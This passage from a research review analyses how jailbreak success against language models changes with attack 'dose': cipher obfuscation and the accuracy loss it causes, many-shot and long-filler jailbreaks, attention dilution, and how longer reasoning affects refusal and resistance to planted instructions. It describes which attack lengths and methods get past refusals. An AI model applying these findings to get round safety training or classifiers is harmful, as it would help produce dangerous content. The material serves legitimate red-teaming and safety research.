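The average tax falls from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. The gap is wider after adjusting for guessing. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5 lost 64% of its advantage over guessing, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 8%.

Better decoding explains much of the trend. The tax from cipher attacks shrank gradually from one model to the next, while the tax from most other attacks dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed below 10%. When Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models, success at decoding correlated closely with success on the questions (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

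Decoding explains only part of the loss in answer quality, because a model must also work out the answer. Guo and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that models reason poorly when they have to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. Answer quality can therefore fall while the recovery rate stays high.

### Reasoning suffers more than recall

Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark needs by comparing accuracy with and without reasoning before the answer, with no jailbreak applied. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, the tax was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

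For the three strongest models, benchmarks that needed more reasoning generally had a higher tax. Haiku 4.5 lost roughly a third of its accuracy on almost every benchmark, probably because it often failed to decode the question and so couldn't reason about it. CloningScenarios had the highest average tax, 24.6%, although reasoning helped less there than on GPQA Diamond. Zhu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and tax suggestive, because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length.

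If the pattern holds for harmful requests, the dose at which success peaks would depend on the request as well as the model. A heavily disguised request for a fact might still get a correct answer at a dose where a request for a multi-step plan no longer does. A success rate that pools both kinds of request would average two different curves.

### Longer attacks cost more

Zhu and colleagues also used the number of tokens a jailbreak adds to the prompt as a rough measure of its complexity. Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to have a higher tax, with a Spearman correlation of 0.69. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the jailbreaks by added tokens and by tax gave the same order. The correlation was 0.59 among the ciphers alone and 0.72 among the other attacks.

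It was weakest on CloningScenarios, at 0.41. The median jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens to those questions, compared with 1,300 to 2,300 on the other benchmarks, so the added text may already have done most of its damage by that length. Zhu and colleagues found no clear evidence that unusual text did more harm than ordinary text after allowing for length.

Token count is a poor measure of dose because the 28 jailbreaks differ in kind. A long prompt might contain a difficult cipher, a detailed story or a list of instructions, and an extra thousand tokens could matter far more in one than in another. The correlation therefore doesn't show what happens when someone uses more of a single jailbreak. It also averages over all the models, so it can't show whether the tax rises more slowly with length in stronger ones.

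### What a smaller tax does to the curve

The tax fits directly into the two-factor model of a peak, if accuracy on harmless questions is a fair guide to the quality of harmful answers:

success = P(not refused) × baseline accuracy × (1 − tax)

Baseline accuracy is the same at every dose, so a higher baseline raises the whole curve without moving its peak. If the jailbreak tax grows more slowly with dose in a stronger model, however, the curve should peak at a higher dose or fall less steeply after the peak.

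The formula also limits how far success can fall. If raising the dose never makes refusal more common, at least as many requests escape refusal at a high dose as at the peak, so only the tax can lower success. The proportional fall from the peak therefore can't be larger than the tax at the high dose.

If success peaks at 60%, Haiku 4.5's average tax of 33.1% could lower it to about 40%, while the 7.7% tax of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking could lower it only to about 55%. By the unpaired formula for the standard error, the fall to 40% would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance with about 50 requests at each dose, but a fall to 55.4% would need nearly 900. Most jailbreak experiments are far too small to distinguish a curve with the smaller fall from a flat one.

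These figures use the average tax over all 28 jailbreaks, and the heaviest ones reduce answer quality more. A few ciphers still caused large losses in every model. A stronger model's curve may therefore also fall steeply, but only at doses higher than the experiment tested. If a curve peaks above a study's maximum dose, the results look the same as those for a curve that levels off.

The results for individual jailbreaks suggest that the fall comes later in stronger models. Zhu and colleagues ranked the jailbreaks separately for each model, from least to most damaging. The tax stayed low for the early part of the ranking and then climbed steeply, and the climb started later in stronger models. These aren't dose-response curves, because ranking the jailbreaks by damage guarantees that the tax rises. But they do show that stronger models can cope with more of the jailbreaks before their accuracy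 drops sharply, which agrees with what Handa and colleagues found with layered encodings.

### Exceptions among the Claude models

The clearest exception is CloningScenarios, where moving Opus 4.6 to maximum thinking raised its tax from 17% to 25%. Its jailbroken accuracy improved from 62.7% to 73.2%, but its baseline accuracy improved more, from 75.8% to 97.0%. On questions like these, a stronger model could give better answers at every dose and still lose accuracy faster as the dose increases.

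This exception rests on very few questions. The published baselines are consistent with a set of only 33, so the jump from 75.8% to 97.0% would be a change from 25 correct answers to 32. All 28 jailbreaks are compared with the same baseline, so if that score was high by chance, the measured tax would be too high for every one of them.

Opus 4.6 also had almost the same average tax as Opus 4.5 until Zhu and colleagues set thinking to the maximum. The last step in the trend therefore comes from giving one model more time to reason, not from a better model. The limit on how far success can fall also depends on the maximum thinking setting, and would be 11.4% for Opus 4.6 at its standard setting.

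A preliminary test with agents goes against the main trend. Zhu and colleagues gave an agent 30 open-ended biology tasks under nine of the jailbreaks, using a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. The tax averaged 40%, compared with 11.4% for Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice questions, and ranged from under 2% to 76%. The ciphers required the agent to keep its work encoded over many steps, which it managed only part of the time. Small errors have more chances to build up in long tasks, so the curve may still have a clear falling side for agents after it has largely disappeared for single answers.

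Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost only about 2% of its accuracy under one attack produced by automated optimisation. Lost competence therefore gives little reason to expect the dose-response curve to fall for every kind of jailbreak.

### Why larger Llama models lost just as much

Nikolić and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about capability. They compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that, for most attacks, the larger models had about the same jailbreak tax as the smaller ones.

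The two studies may have tested models in different ranges of ability. Without a jailbreak, the largest Llama model scored 82.8% on WMDP questions about biology, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model in the later study, scored 82.2%. The prompts differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the Llama models' range seems to end roughly where the Claude models' range begins. The jailbreak tax might only start to shrink above that level.

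The attacks also differed. Most of those in the Claude study were fixed ciphers, which a capable enough model can decode. The attacks that most reduced the Llama models' answer quality used another language model to rewrite the prompt. In some versions, Nikolić and colleagues told that model not to change the question, but a rewrite can still lose or distort a detail. The target model can't recover information that is no longer in the prompt, however capable it is.

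Part of the improvement among the Claude models may come from keeping the best of ten ways of asking. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 most often did best when they answered immediately, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking most often did best when they first wrote out the decoded question. The stronger models therefore gained more from the extra help, and the difference between models would probably be smaller with one plain prompt throughout.

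The studies also seem to disagree about difficult tasks because they compared different things. Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax did not consistently increase from school mathematics to competition problems, all of which require reasoning. Zhu and colleagues compared reasoning with recall. Reasoning could suffer more than recall even if hard reasoning suffers no more than easy reasoning.

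Evidence from other model families is mixed. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tests models on a related task, finding security flaws in code that has been made hard to read. Large commercial models outside the Claude family generally lost less performance than small open ones, and models with more than 8 billion parameters were noticeably more robust than smaller ones. In the Qwen and Llama families, however, reasoning models were more likely to get worse. Zhu and colleagues expect their trend to hold in other families, but they tested only Claude.

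### From harmless questions to harmful requests

Zhu and colleagues measured the tax separately from refusal. Most of their jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and their harmless questions gave the models little reason to refuse. They counted accuracy over all the questions, so any refusal of a suspicious-looking prompt would count as lost accuracy. Testing the two-factor model requires measuring refusal and answer quality together as the dose of one jailbreak rises, and nobody has yet done this on these models.

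Performance on the harmless questions may also be a poor guide to performance on harmful requests. A multiple-choice question lists the one correct answer among its options, whereas a harmful request may call for a long set of instructions in which one wrong step makes the rest useless. The large performance loss in agents suggests that multiple-choice tests could understate the loss on such requests.

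If jailbreaks reduce the quality of stronger models' answers less, fewer attacks will fail because the answers are bad, and safety will depend more on refusal and classifiers. Stronger models don't necessarily refuse more reliably. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute reports that differences in capability account for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the gains in resistance to developers' work on safeguards.

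Some recent models nevertheless give fewer unsafe replies when a jailbreak is added, and lost competence may not be the reason. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe replies from 11.1% to 18.7%, but lowered it for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The jailbreaks may have confused these models or made the requests look suspicious enough to refuse. Lost competence would probably matter less in stronger models, but refusals triggered by suspicious prompts could stay as common or increase. The dose-response curve could therefore still fall after its peak in models that still know the answer.

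## Long contexts: many harmful examples compared with plain filler

A model can still answer a plainly worded harmful request if enough text comes before it. During 2023, developers expanded the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested how an attacker could use the extra room. Before each harmful request, they put a made-up conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another.

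The dose is the number of harmful examples, or "shots", in the prompt. Each example also makes the prompt longer, so a rising curve could come from the content of the examples or from length alone. Later experiments with harmless and meaningless text help separate the two.

With eight harmful examples in the prompt, Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, gave harmful answers to at most 1.2% of requests in each of four categories. With 205 examples, the rate was 39% to 73%, depending on the category. The published rates are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 requests per category. If so, the rate was clearly still rising in three categories, where it increased by 10 to 21 percentage points between 128 and 205 examples. In the fourth, discrimination, it rose only from 64% to 68%, which could be chance (z = 0.7) or the start of a plateau.

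### A power law for harmful examples

When almost every attempt fails, success rates can't show whether a few more examples help, so Anil and colleagues also measured how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer. They used the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer, averaged over many questions and sets of examples. An NLL of 0 means the model is certain to give the answer, an NLL of 1 corresponds to a probability of 37%, and an NLL of 5 corresponds to 0.7%.

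The NLL followed a power law:

NLL(n) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the height of the curve, α sets how quickly the NLL falls as examples are added, and K is the level it approaches with unlimited examples. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes. The table shows an invented case with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0.

| Examples | NLL | Probability of the answer |
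|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the NLL. The formula can't produce a peak, because when C and α are positive, every added example lowers the NLL and so raises the probability of the harmful answer, which levels off at e^(−K).

Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised C but left α almost unchanged. If training doubled C to 16 in the invented case, the NLL would reach 1 at 256 examples instead of 64. The jailbreak would need more examples, but it would still work in a long enough context window.

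The NLL is a reliable measure of success only when the answer is short. On yes-or-no questions, the probability of the harmful answer is close to a success rate. But a long answer can be worded in many ways, and the probability of any exact wording is tiny. On the harmful requests put to Claude 2.0, the NLL was in the hundreds, even though the model often gave some harmful answer. A steady fall in the NLL therefore doesn't guarantee a steady rise in success.

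### Learning from the examples

Anil and colleagues attribute the power law to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They found the same kind of curve on six sets of questions unrelated to safety. On many tasks, larger models had a larger α, meaning they learned faster from examples.

The content of the examples mattered too. When the request concerned deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mix from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. A model seems to need varied examples before it extends the pattern to a new topic.

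A simplified model in the same paper shows how a power law could arise. It assumes that one part of the network averages a signal from each of the n examples and that the answer depends on this average. As n grows, the average settles down, and the expected success rate approaches a limit:

success(n) ≈ limit + c/n

The constant c depends on how the rest of the network responds to variation in the average. Success rises towards the limit if c is negative and falls towards it if c is positive. This simplified model therefore predicts a curve without a peak, but doesn't by itself explain why success rises.

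Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, also found the power law in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, using three sets of examples. Unlike the earlier paper, they found that training made the slope much flatter. They trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot prompts that ended in an appropriate reply. On one set of harmful questions the slope reversed, so more examples made the harmful answer less likely.

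The two studies may have reached different results because their training prompts contained different numbers of examples. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to 10 examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with 8 to 65 examples and tested with up to 48, so their training covered nearly all of their test lengths. Their result shows that training can change the curve's shape within that range, but not what happens beyond it.

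### Where the rise stopped

*PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, using prompts with up to 128 examples. It compared plain many-shot prompts with a strengthened variant that changed which examples were used and what they contained. Each request had three tries and counted as a success if any of them worked.

| Examples | Plain | Strengthened |
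|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 3.1% | 20.2% |
| 16 | 16.2% | 42.7% |
| 32 | 31.9% | 61.3% |
| 64 | 45.0% | 74.2% |
| 128 | 41.9% | 57.7% |

Both curves are highest at 64 examples, but the plain curve may have levelled off after that rather than fallen. Its measured fall between 64 and 128 examples is 0.031, which is one standard error of the difference (with 520 requests, the standard error at each point is about 0.022). The strengthened variant fell by 0.165 with a standard error of 0.029, which gives a z-score of 5.7.

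A second test set of 400 requests gave the same pattern. The plain curve fell from 43.0% to 40.3% (z = 0.8) and the strengthened one from 64.3% to 55.0% (z = 2.7). Ma and colleagues also tested four partly strengthened variants, and success fell between 64 and 128 examples for all of them on both test sets. These comparisons share a model and requests, so they aren't independent, but their agreement makes it more likely that the plain curve really falls. The exact peak is uncertain because no test used a number of examples between 32 and 64 or between 64 and 128.

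Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall. A model with 8 billion parameters may retain less of a long prompt than a larger model, and developers may have trained newer models to resist many-shot prompts with particular numbers of examples. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against long-context attacks, but Ma and colleagues had no evidence of how many examples the prompts in that training contained.

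Their second scoring method counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so a jumbled or off-topic reply would usually pass. By this measure, the strengthened variant's success rate still fell from 79.0% to 63.3%, almost as steeply as before. The share of requests with a refusal phrase in all three replies therefore rose from 21% to 37%. Most of the fall came from refusals returning, whereas lost comprehension seems to explain much of the fall in the obfuscation curves.

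This result is evidence against the idea that Llama-3.1-8B lost track of the request. Weak long-context ability could still play a part if the model lost track of the examples and returned to its usual refusals. Training against long many-shot prompts would produce the same result, and Ackerman and Panickssery's reversed slope shows that such training can work.

Not all models of this size show the peak. On the same 520 requests, GLM-4-9B reached 34% with 8 examples and stayed between 32% and 36% up to 128 examples, while the shape of Qwen-2.5-7B's curve depends on the scoring method.

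### Harmless and meaningless filler

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied both the content and the length of the added text. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, a mixture, one example repeated many times, ordinary prose, or meaningless placeholder text. They used 50 harmful requests and repeated each experiment with the examples in five different orders.

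Each prompt also began with an instruction, which in most comparisons was a role-play instruction designed to weaken refusal. The results below therefore show the effect of adding filler to another jailbreak technique. They are for Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative of the model that Ma and colleagues tested, and each example was about 250 tokens long.

| Examples | Approximate tokens | Harmful | Half and half | Harmless |
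|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 46.9% | 31.5% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 48.7% | 93.0% | 89.5% |
| 8 | 2,000 | 4.0% | 29.0% | 89.5% |
| 32 | 8,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 44.5% |
| 128 | 32,000 | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 256 | 64,000 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| 512 | 128,000 | 84.8% | 67.7% | 33.1% |

With all three kinds of filler, the success rate rises early, falls almost to zero, and rises again near the maximum length. The paper's error bars measure only the variation between orderings, not how results might differ with another set of 50 requests. Still, the main swings in each column are too large to be due to chance.

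Success rises, falls and then rises again, so the curve is not a simple inverted U. A study that stopped at 256 examples would have found an inverted U, and one that started at 128 would have found only the rebound. The early peak depends on the instruction. With a plain, helpful instruction, success on Llama-3.1-70B stayed at or below 6% up to 256 examples, then jumped to 78% at 512.

The model may have started refusing again at middle lengths because the role-play instruction lost its influence as the context grew. The instruction came first and the request came last, so adding filler moved them further apart. Kim and colleagues instead connect this phase to a general decline in how well models use long contexts. Moving the instruction next to the request would help distinguish the two explanations.

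The rebound depended more on length than on the number of examples. Kim and colleagues filled 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, success at the full length was 92% with long examples, 87% with medium ones and 64% with short ones. At half that length, it was 22%, 7% and 4%. The number of examples is therefore an incomplete measure of dose, because the same number can mean very different amounts of text.

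Some models never rebounded. With the plain instruction and 512 harmful examples, success was 92% on Qwen2.5-7B, 22% on Qwen2.5-14B, 4% on Qwen2.5-72B and 0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-70B reached 78%, so size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. It is also unclear how harmful the replies were at these lengths. Kim and colleagues told the judge to look mainly at whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so it may have counted poor answers as successes.

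The curve for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was closer to an inverted U. With ordinary prose as filler, the success rate rose from 15.6% to 48.8%, then fell to 0.6% at the longest length. The rate didn't rebound, but this model's context window is much longer than 128,000 tokens, so the experiment didn't test what happens near its limit.

### What harmless filler means for in-context learning

On the Llama models, harmless examples generally worked as well as harmful ones or better. They should have worked less well if harmful examples work by teaching the model to give harmful answers. Repeating a single example also worked better than using many different harmful ones, and meaningless text did at least as well as harmful examples. The Qwen models resisted repeated and meaningless filler better.

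In-context learning, understood more broadly, could also explain why harmless examples work. The assistant answers every question in both the harmful and the harmless conversations, so the model might learn to answer whatever comes next. But meaningless prose also works, and it contains no questions or answers to imitate, so some of the effect must come from the length or unfamiliarity of the prompt.

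The original account does fit Llama-3.1-8B before Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Kim and colleagues found that harmful examples made this base version much more likely to answer harmful requests, while harmless ones did not. After training, the model resisted harmful examples better but became more vulnerable to harmless ones. As distribution shift would predict, training may have taught it to recognise the familiar attack but not prepared it for other long prompts.

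The NLL can also keep falling when the attack doesn't work. On Llama-3.1-8B, Kim and colleagues saw it fall steadily as they added harmful examples, while the success rate stayed close to zero at most doses. The power law is compatible with a flat success curve because examples can make the wording and format of a harmful answer more predictable without making the model more likely to begin one.

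These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ma and colleagues, who reached a 45% success rate on the same model with 64 plain examples. Kim and colleagues had no successes with 64 harmful examples under the plain or role-play instruction. They used only requests that the models they checked had refused when asked directly, and took one reply to each prompt, whereas Ma and colleagues allowed three tries. Kim and colleagues also drew their examples from public datasets, while Ma and colleagues generated new ones with models that had no safety training. Kim and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar examples may be more effective, which might also explain why they did not find the benefit from varied topics that Anil and colleagues reported.

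### How attention dilution would work

Attention dilution offers a reason why any kind of filler might weaken refusal. When a model processes a word, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a score s, which reflects how relevant that token seems. A function called the softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all tokens j)

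Suppose a prompt has N tokens, of which h express the harmful request. Let each harmful token score δ higher than each of the others. The total share of attention on the harmful tokens is then

A = h × e^δ / (h × e^δ + N − h)

With h = 10 and δ = 3, each harmful token gets about 20 times as much attention as a filler token. The harmful tokens still lose most of the total as the prompt grows:

| Tokens in the prompt | Share on the 10 harmful tokens |
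|---|---|
| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |

In long prompts, making the text ten times longer divides the share by about ten. A model can prevent this by scoring the harmful words higher. To keep the share at 69% in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, δ would have to rise from 3 to about 10. Some attention heads may therefore resist dilution, particularly if they have learned to single out harmful words.

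If refusing and following the request both depend on this share, the shape of the curve depends on which fails first. Suppose the model refuses when the share is at least 10% and can follow the request when it is at least 1%. With the numbers above, the jailbreak would work only in prompts of between about 1,800 and 19,900 tokens, so the curve would have a peak. If the two thresholds were swapped, the model would become unable to follow the request before it stopped refusing, and the jailbreak would never work.

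Dilution of the harmful words can't by itself produce the rise, fall and rebound in success rate on Llama-3.1-70B, because their share only decreases as filler is added. It could do so combined with other effects, such as the weakening influence of a role-play instruction. Dilution alone also doesn't explain why the rebound was so sudden. Going from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens halves the share, as each earlier doubling did, yet the success rate jumped from 4% to 85%. The cause could be a sharp threshold or a breakdown near the maximum length the model supports.

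Ma and colleagues measured attention in a prompt with 32 examples. In later examples, a larger share of attention went to earlier examples and a smaller share to the example's own words, until the shares levelled off at about 24 examples. This is consistent with dilution, whose effect on attention also slows as examples accumulate. However, success on Llama-3.1-8B rose by another 13 points between 32 and 64 examples, so attention to earlier examples doesn't predict where the curve peaks. The more direct measurements of refusal inside a model come from work on long reasoning, not long prompts.

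Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, argue that distraction is not the main cause. They tracked the internal activations for a harmful request on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as they added between 1 and 16 harmful examples. The activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the one typical of harmless requests. The researchers think the examples act like a temporary round of training on harmful data.

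Steady movement doesn't show that the examples act like harmful training, because dilution would also make the request look less harmful as the context grew. Comparing them with harmless filler of the same length would be a better test, since only harmful examples should act like harmful training. The proposed formula also averages the effect over the examples, so it predicts that the shift will level off rather than keep growing. These measurements cover only the rising side of the curve, since 16 examples is well below the 64 at which Ma and colleagues found a peak.

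Brief safety text can restore refusal even in a long prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues greatly reduced the attack's success rate by adding one example of a refusal after the request. Anil and colleagues put a warning before and after the prompt, and the success rate with 205 examples fell from 61% to 2%. The models could evidently still refuse. A warning of a few dozen words would have little effect if every token counted equally, so its meaning or its position near the end must give it extra weight.

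### When filler makes models refuse more

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, found that refusal can rise as well as fall as filler is added, whereas it should fall if dilution were the main effect of length. They gave four models harmful and harmless multi-step tasks using simulated tools, with up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description. They measured how often each model refused and how much of each task it completed.

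Filler made GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, go from refusing about 5% of harmful tasks to about 40%. Over the same range, its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. When Hadeliya and colleagues extended the filler to 800,000 tokens, the model refused less often, but its performance continued to worsen.

By contrast, xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of harmful tasks without filler and far fewer with 200,000 tokens of it, though the paper gives the final figure as about 10% in one place and half the original rate in another. The model did not complete more harmful tasks as its refusals dropped, and by that length its score had fallen to zero even on harmless ones. A study that measured only refusals would therefore have recorded a major loss of safety.

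DeepSeek-V3.1's score on harmful tasks followed a small inverted U. It rose as filler increased to 50,000 tokens and refusals became slightly less common, then returned to about its starting level when refusals jumped near the model's length limit. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length, so its scores were too low to show much of a curve.

Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that safety training caused the extra refusals. A model might decline because it can't make sense of a prompt full of random tokens, or because it has lost track of the task. Filters outside the models may also have contributed, since the researchers accessed the models through commercial services. Comparing refusals of harmful and harmless tasks at each context length would show whether the models were still responding to harm.

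On GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance fell more slowly when the filler came before the task than when it came after. The attention formula has no term for position, so a full account of dilution would need attention scores that fall with distance. The many-shot experiments put the request last, where it should be easiest for a model to follow, so a harmful request in the middle of a long document might give a different curve.

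*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scatters fragments of a harmful aim through contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, then asks 15 models a neutral question that requires them to combine the fragments. Its main score is the share of replies that don't fulfil the harmful aim. A model that fails to connect the fragments gets the same credit as one that understands the aim and refuses, so worse comprehension at greater lengths would look like an improvement in safety.

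## Long reasoning: when thinking more strengthens or weakens refusal

In a long-context jailbreak, the user supplies the extra text. A reasoning model also adds its own by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps can run to thousands of tokens, and many developers hide them from users.

Reasoning could strengthen or weaken refusal. It gives the model more computation to work out what a request is for and whether to refuse it, which should make jailbreaks fail more often. But it also puts more text between the request and the answer, which should weaken refusal if the attention dilution explanation is right. Reasoning also helps the model decode requests written in cipher.

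The dose here is the length of the reasoning, which researchers vary in several ways. Some use developers' effort settings, which influence the length but don't set it exactly. Others cut the reasoning off early, stop the model from ending it, or ask for more of it in the prompt. These interventions can change more than the length, so results from different studies aren't strictly comparable.

### OpenAI's evidence that reasoning helps

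Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini with varying amounts of reasoning. Many of their tests involved no harmful request. In the arithmetic tests, for example, they told the model to ignore a marked stretch of text in which an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. At any given attack strength, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most tests with instructions planted in web pages.

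When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, success followed an inverted U, rising and then falling as the model reasoned more. With very little reasoning the attack failed, probably because the model couldn't carry out the extra step. Both factors in the two-factor model move in the opposite direction from how they move under obfuscation. More reasoning makes the language model better able to follow the attacker's instruction but also more likely to reject it. The task is harmless, so the curve measures resistance to planted instructions rather than refusal of harmful requests.

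Results on harmful requests were mixed. The researchers applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 requests and scored the worst tenth of the replies to each request. By this measure, safety improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But when another model could keep rewriting a request for up to 25 attempts, it succeeded quickly at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blame the scoring, because the rewritten requests often had no clear harmful purpose and answering them might not have broken OpenAI's rules. If so, the rewriting test can't show whether reasoning strengthens refusal.

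Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried these prompts at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

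The fall from 36% to 19% has a z-score of 2.5, with 80 prompts at each level. Part of it may come from the choice of prompts, because level 1 was tested on prompts that had worked against levels 2 to 5, while level 5 was tested on prompts that had worked against levels 1 to 4. If prompts that work against more reasoning are stronger, level 1 had the harder test. The number of attempts doesn't have this problem, and it also suggests that more reasoning strengthens refusal.

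Within every setting except the lowest, though, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. A difficult attack could also cause both long reasoning and a harmful answer, so the comparison doesn't show that the length itself made attacks succeed.

More reasoning made GPT-5.6-Terra, a newer OpenAI model, only slightly more resistant to prompt injections. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), single attempts succeeded 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. Success also fell as effort rose on a second benchmark, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but some groups of tasks didn't follow the trend.

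### Replies from open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) replied to OpenAI in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, which tested 12 open models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. More reasoning again helped models resist planted instructions. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of them at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. Refusal of harmful requests hardly changed with the limit, and Qwen3-8B refused around 70% throughout.

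Wu and colleagues found the opposite trend only when they scored the reasoning text instead of the final answer. On harmful requests, safety by this measure fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning got longer. They explain that each extra token is another chance for something harmful to appear, just as each extra try is another chance for a jailbreak to succeed. If every token carried a risk of 0.01%, the chance of at least one harmful token would be 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This chance rises with length even if the model never becomes less likely to refuse. The drop in safety matters where users can read the reasoning, but it isn't evidence that long reasoning weakens refusal.

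Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found the opposite trend in final answers. They gave four open models 2,500 harmful prompts, including 2,000 jailbreaks. They cut the reasoning to various fractions of its natural length, starting from none, and also forced the models to continue past their usual stopping point. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more as reasoning grew towards its natural length. Extending the reasoning beyond that changed compliance little, so the curve rises and then levels off.

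The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, complied with fewer harmful prompts when it reasoned more, but it also refused more harmless ones. The other three complied with more harmful prompts and refused fewer harmless ones. More reasoning seems to have changed how willing each model was to answer in general, without making it better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. For 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, the usual outcome was the same with and without reasoning.

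One result hints at an inverted U for harmful requests. *SafeChain* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 models were least safe at their default reasoning length. They were safer with extra-long or shortened reasoning, and safest with none. But each condition used a different intervention, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Ri and colleagues saw refusal recover when they extended the reasoning.

Model size may also matter. *SafeRBench* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning made the smallest and largest models less safe and the mid-sized ones safer. A study of a single model could therefore find either effect, depending on the model's size.

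### Two small tests of reasoning length

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* presents the best-known evidence that long reasoning weakens refusal. Its attack leads a model through long, unrelated reasoning before the model answers a harmful request. The attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests on four commercial models, but the researchers didn't measure success at a series of controlled reasoning lengths. Two smaller tests come closer to a dose-response curve.

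The first was a pilot with 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, an open reasoning model. The model complied with 27% when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned naturally and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. Both increases are unlikely to be due to chance, with z-scores of 3.6 and 4.5. However, the last condition also changed the prompt, and the new wording may itself have encouraged compliance. The pilot tested only three reasoning lengths and compliance was highest at the longest, so it can't show whether compliance would eventually fall.

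The second test applied the attack to GPT-5-mini at three effort settings, with 50 requests. The attack succeeded on 36 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low effort and 34 (68%) at high effort. These differences are too small to establish an inverted U. By the unpaired formula, the rise from minimal to low effort has a z-score of 0.5, and the fall from low to high effort has one of 0.9. The 95% interval for the change from low to high effort runs from a fall of 26 percentage points to a rise of 10.

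Pairing the requests wouldn't make the peak statistically significant. In the most favourable case, only four requests changed between low and high effort, all from success to failure. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. By the unpaired formula, an eight-point fall would need about 240 requests per setting to reach the usual significance threshold. The figures also fit a flat curve or a steady decline, and the researchers caution that the effort setting is not the same as reasoning length.

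### Refusal dilution inside the model

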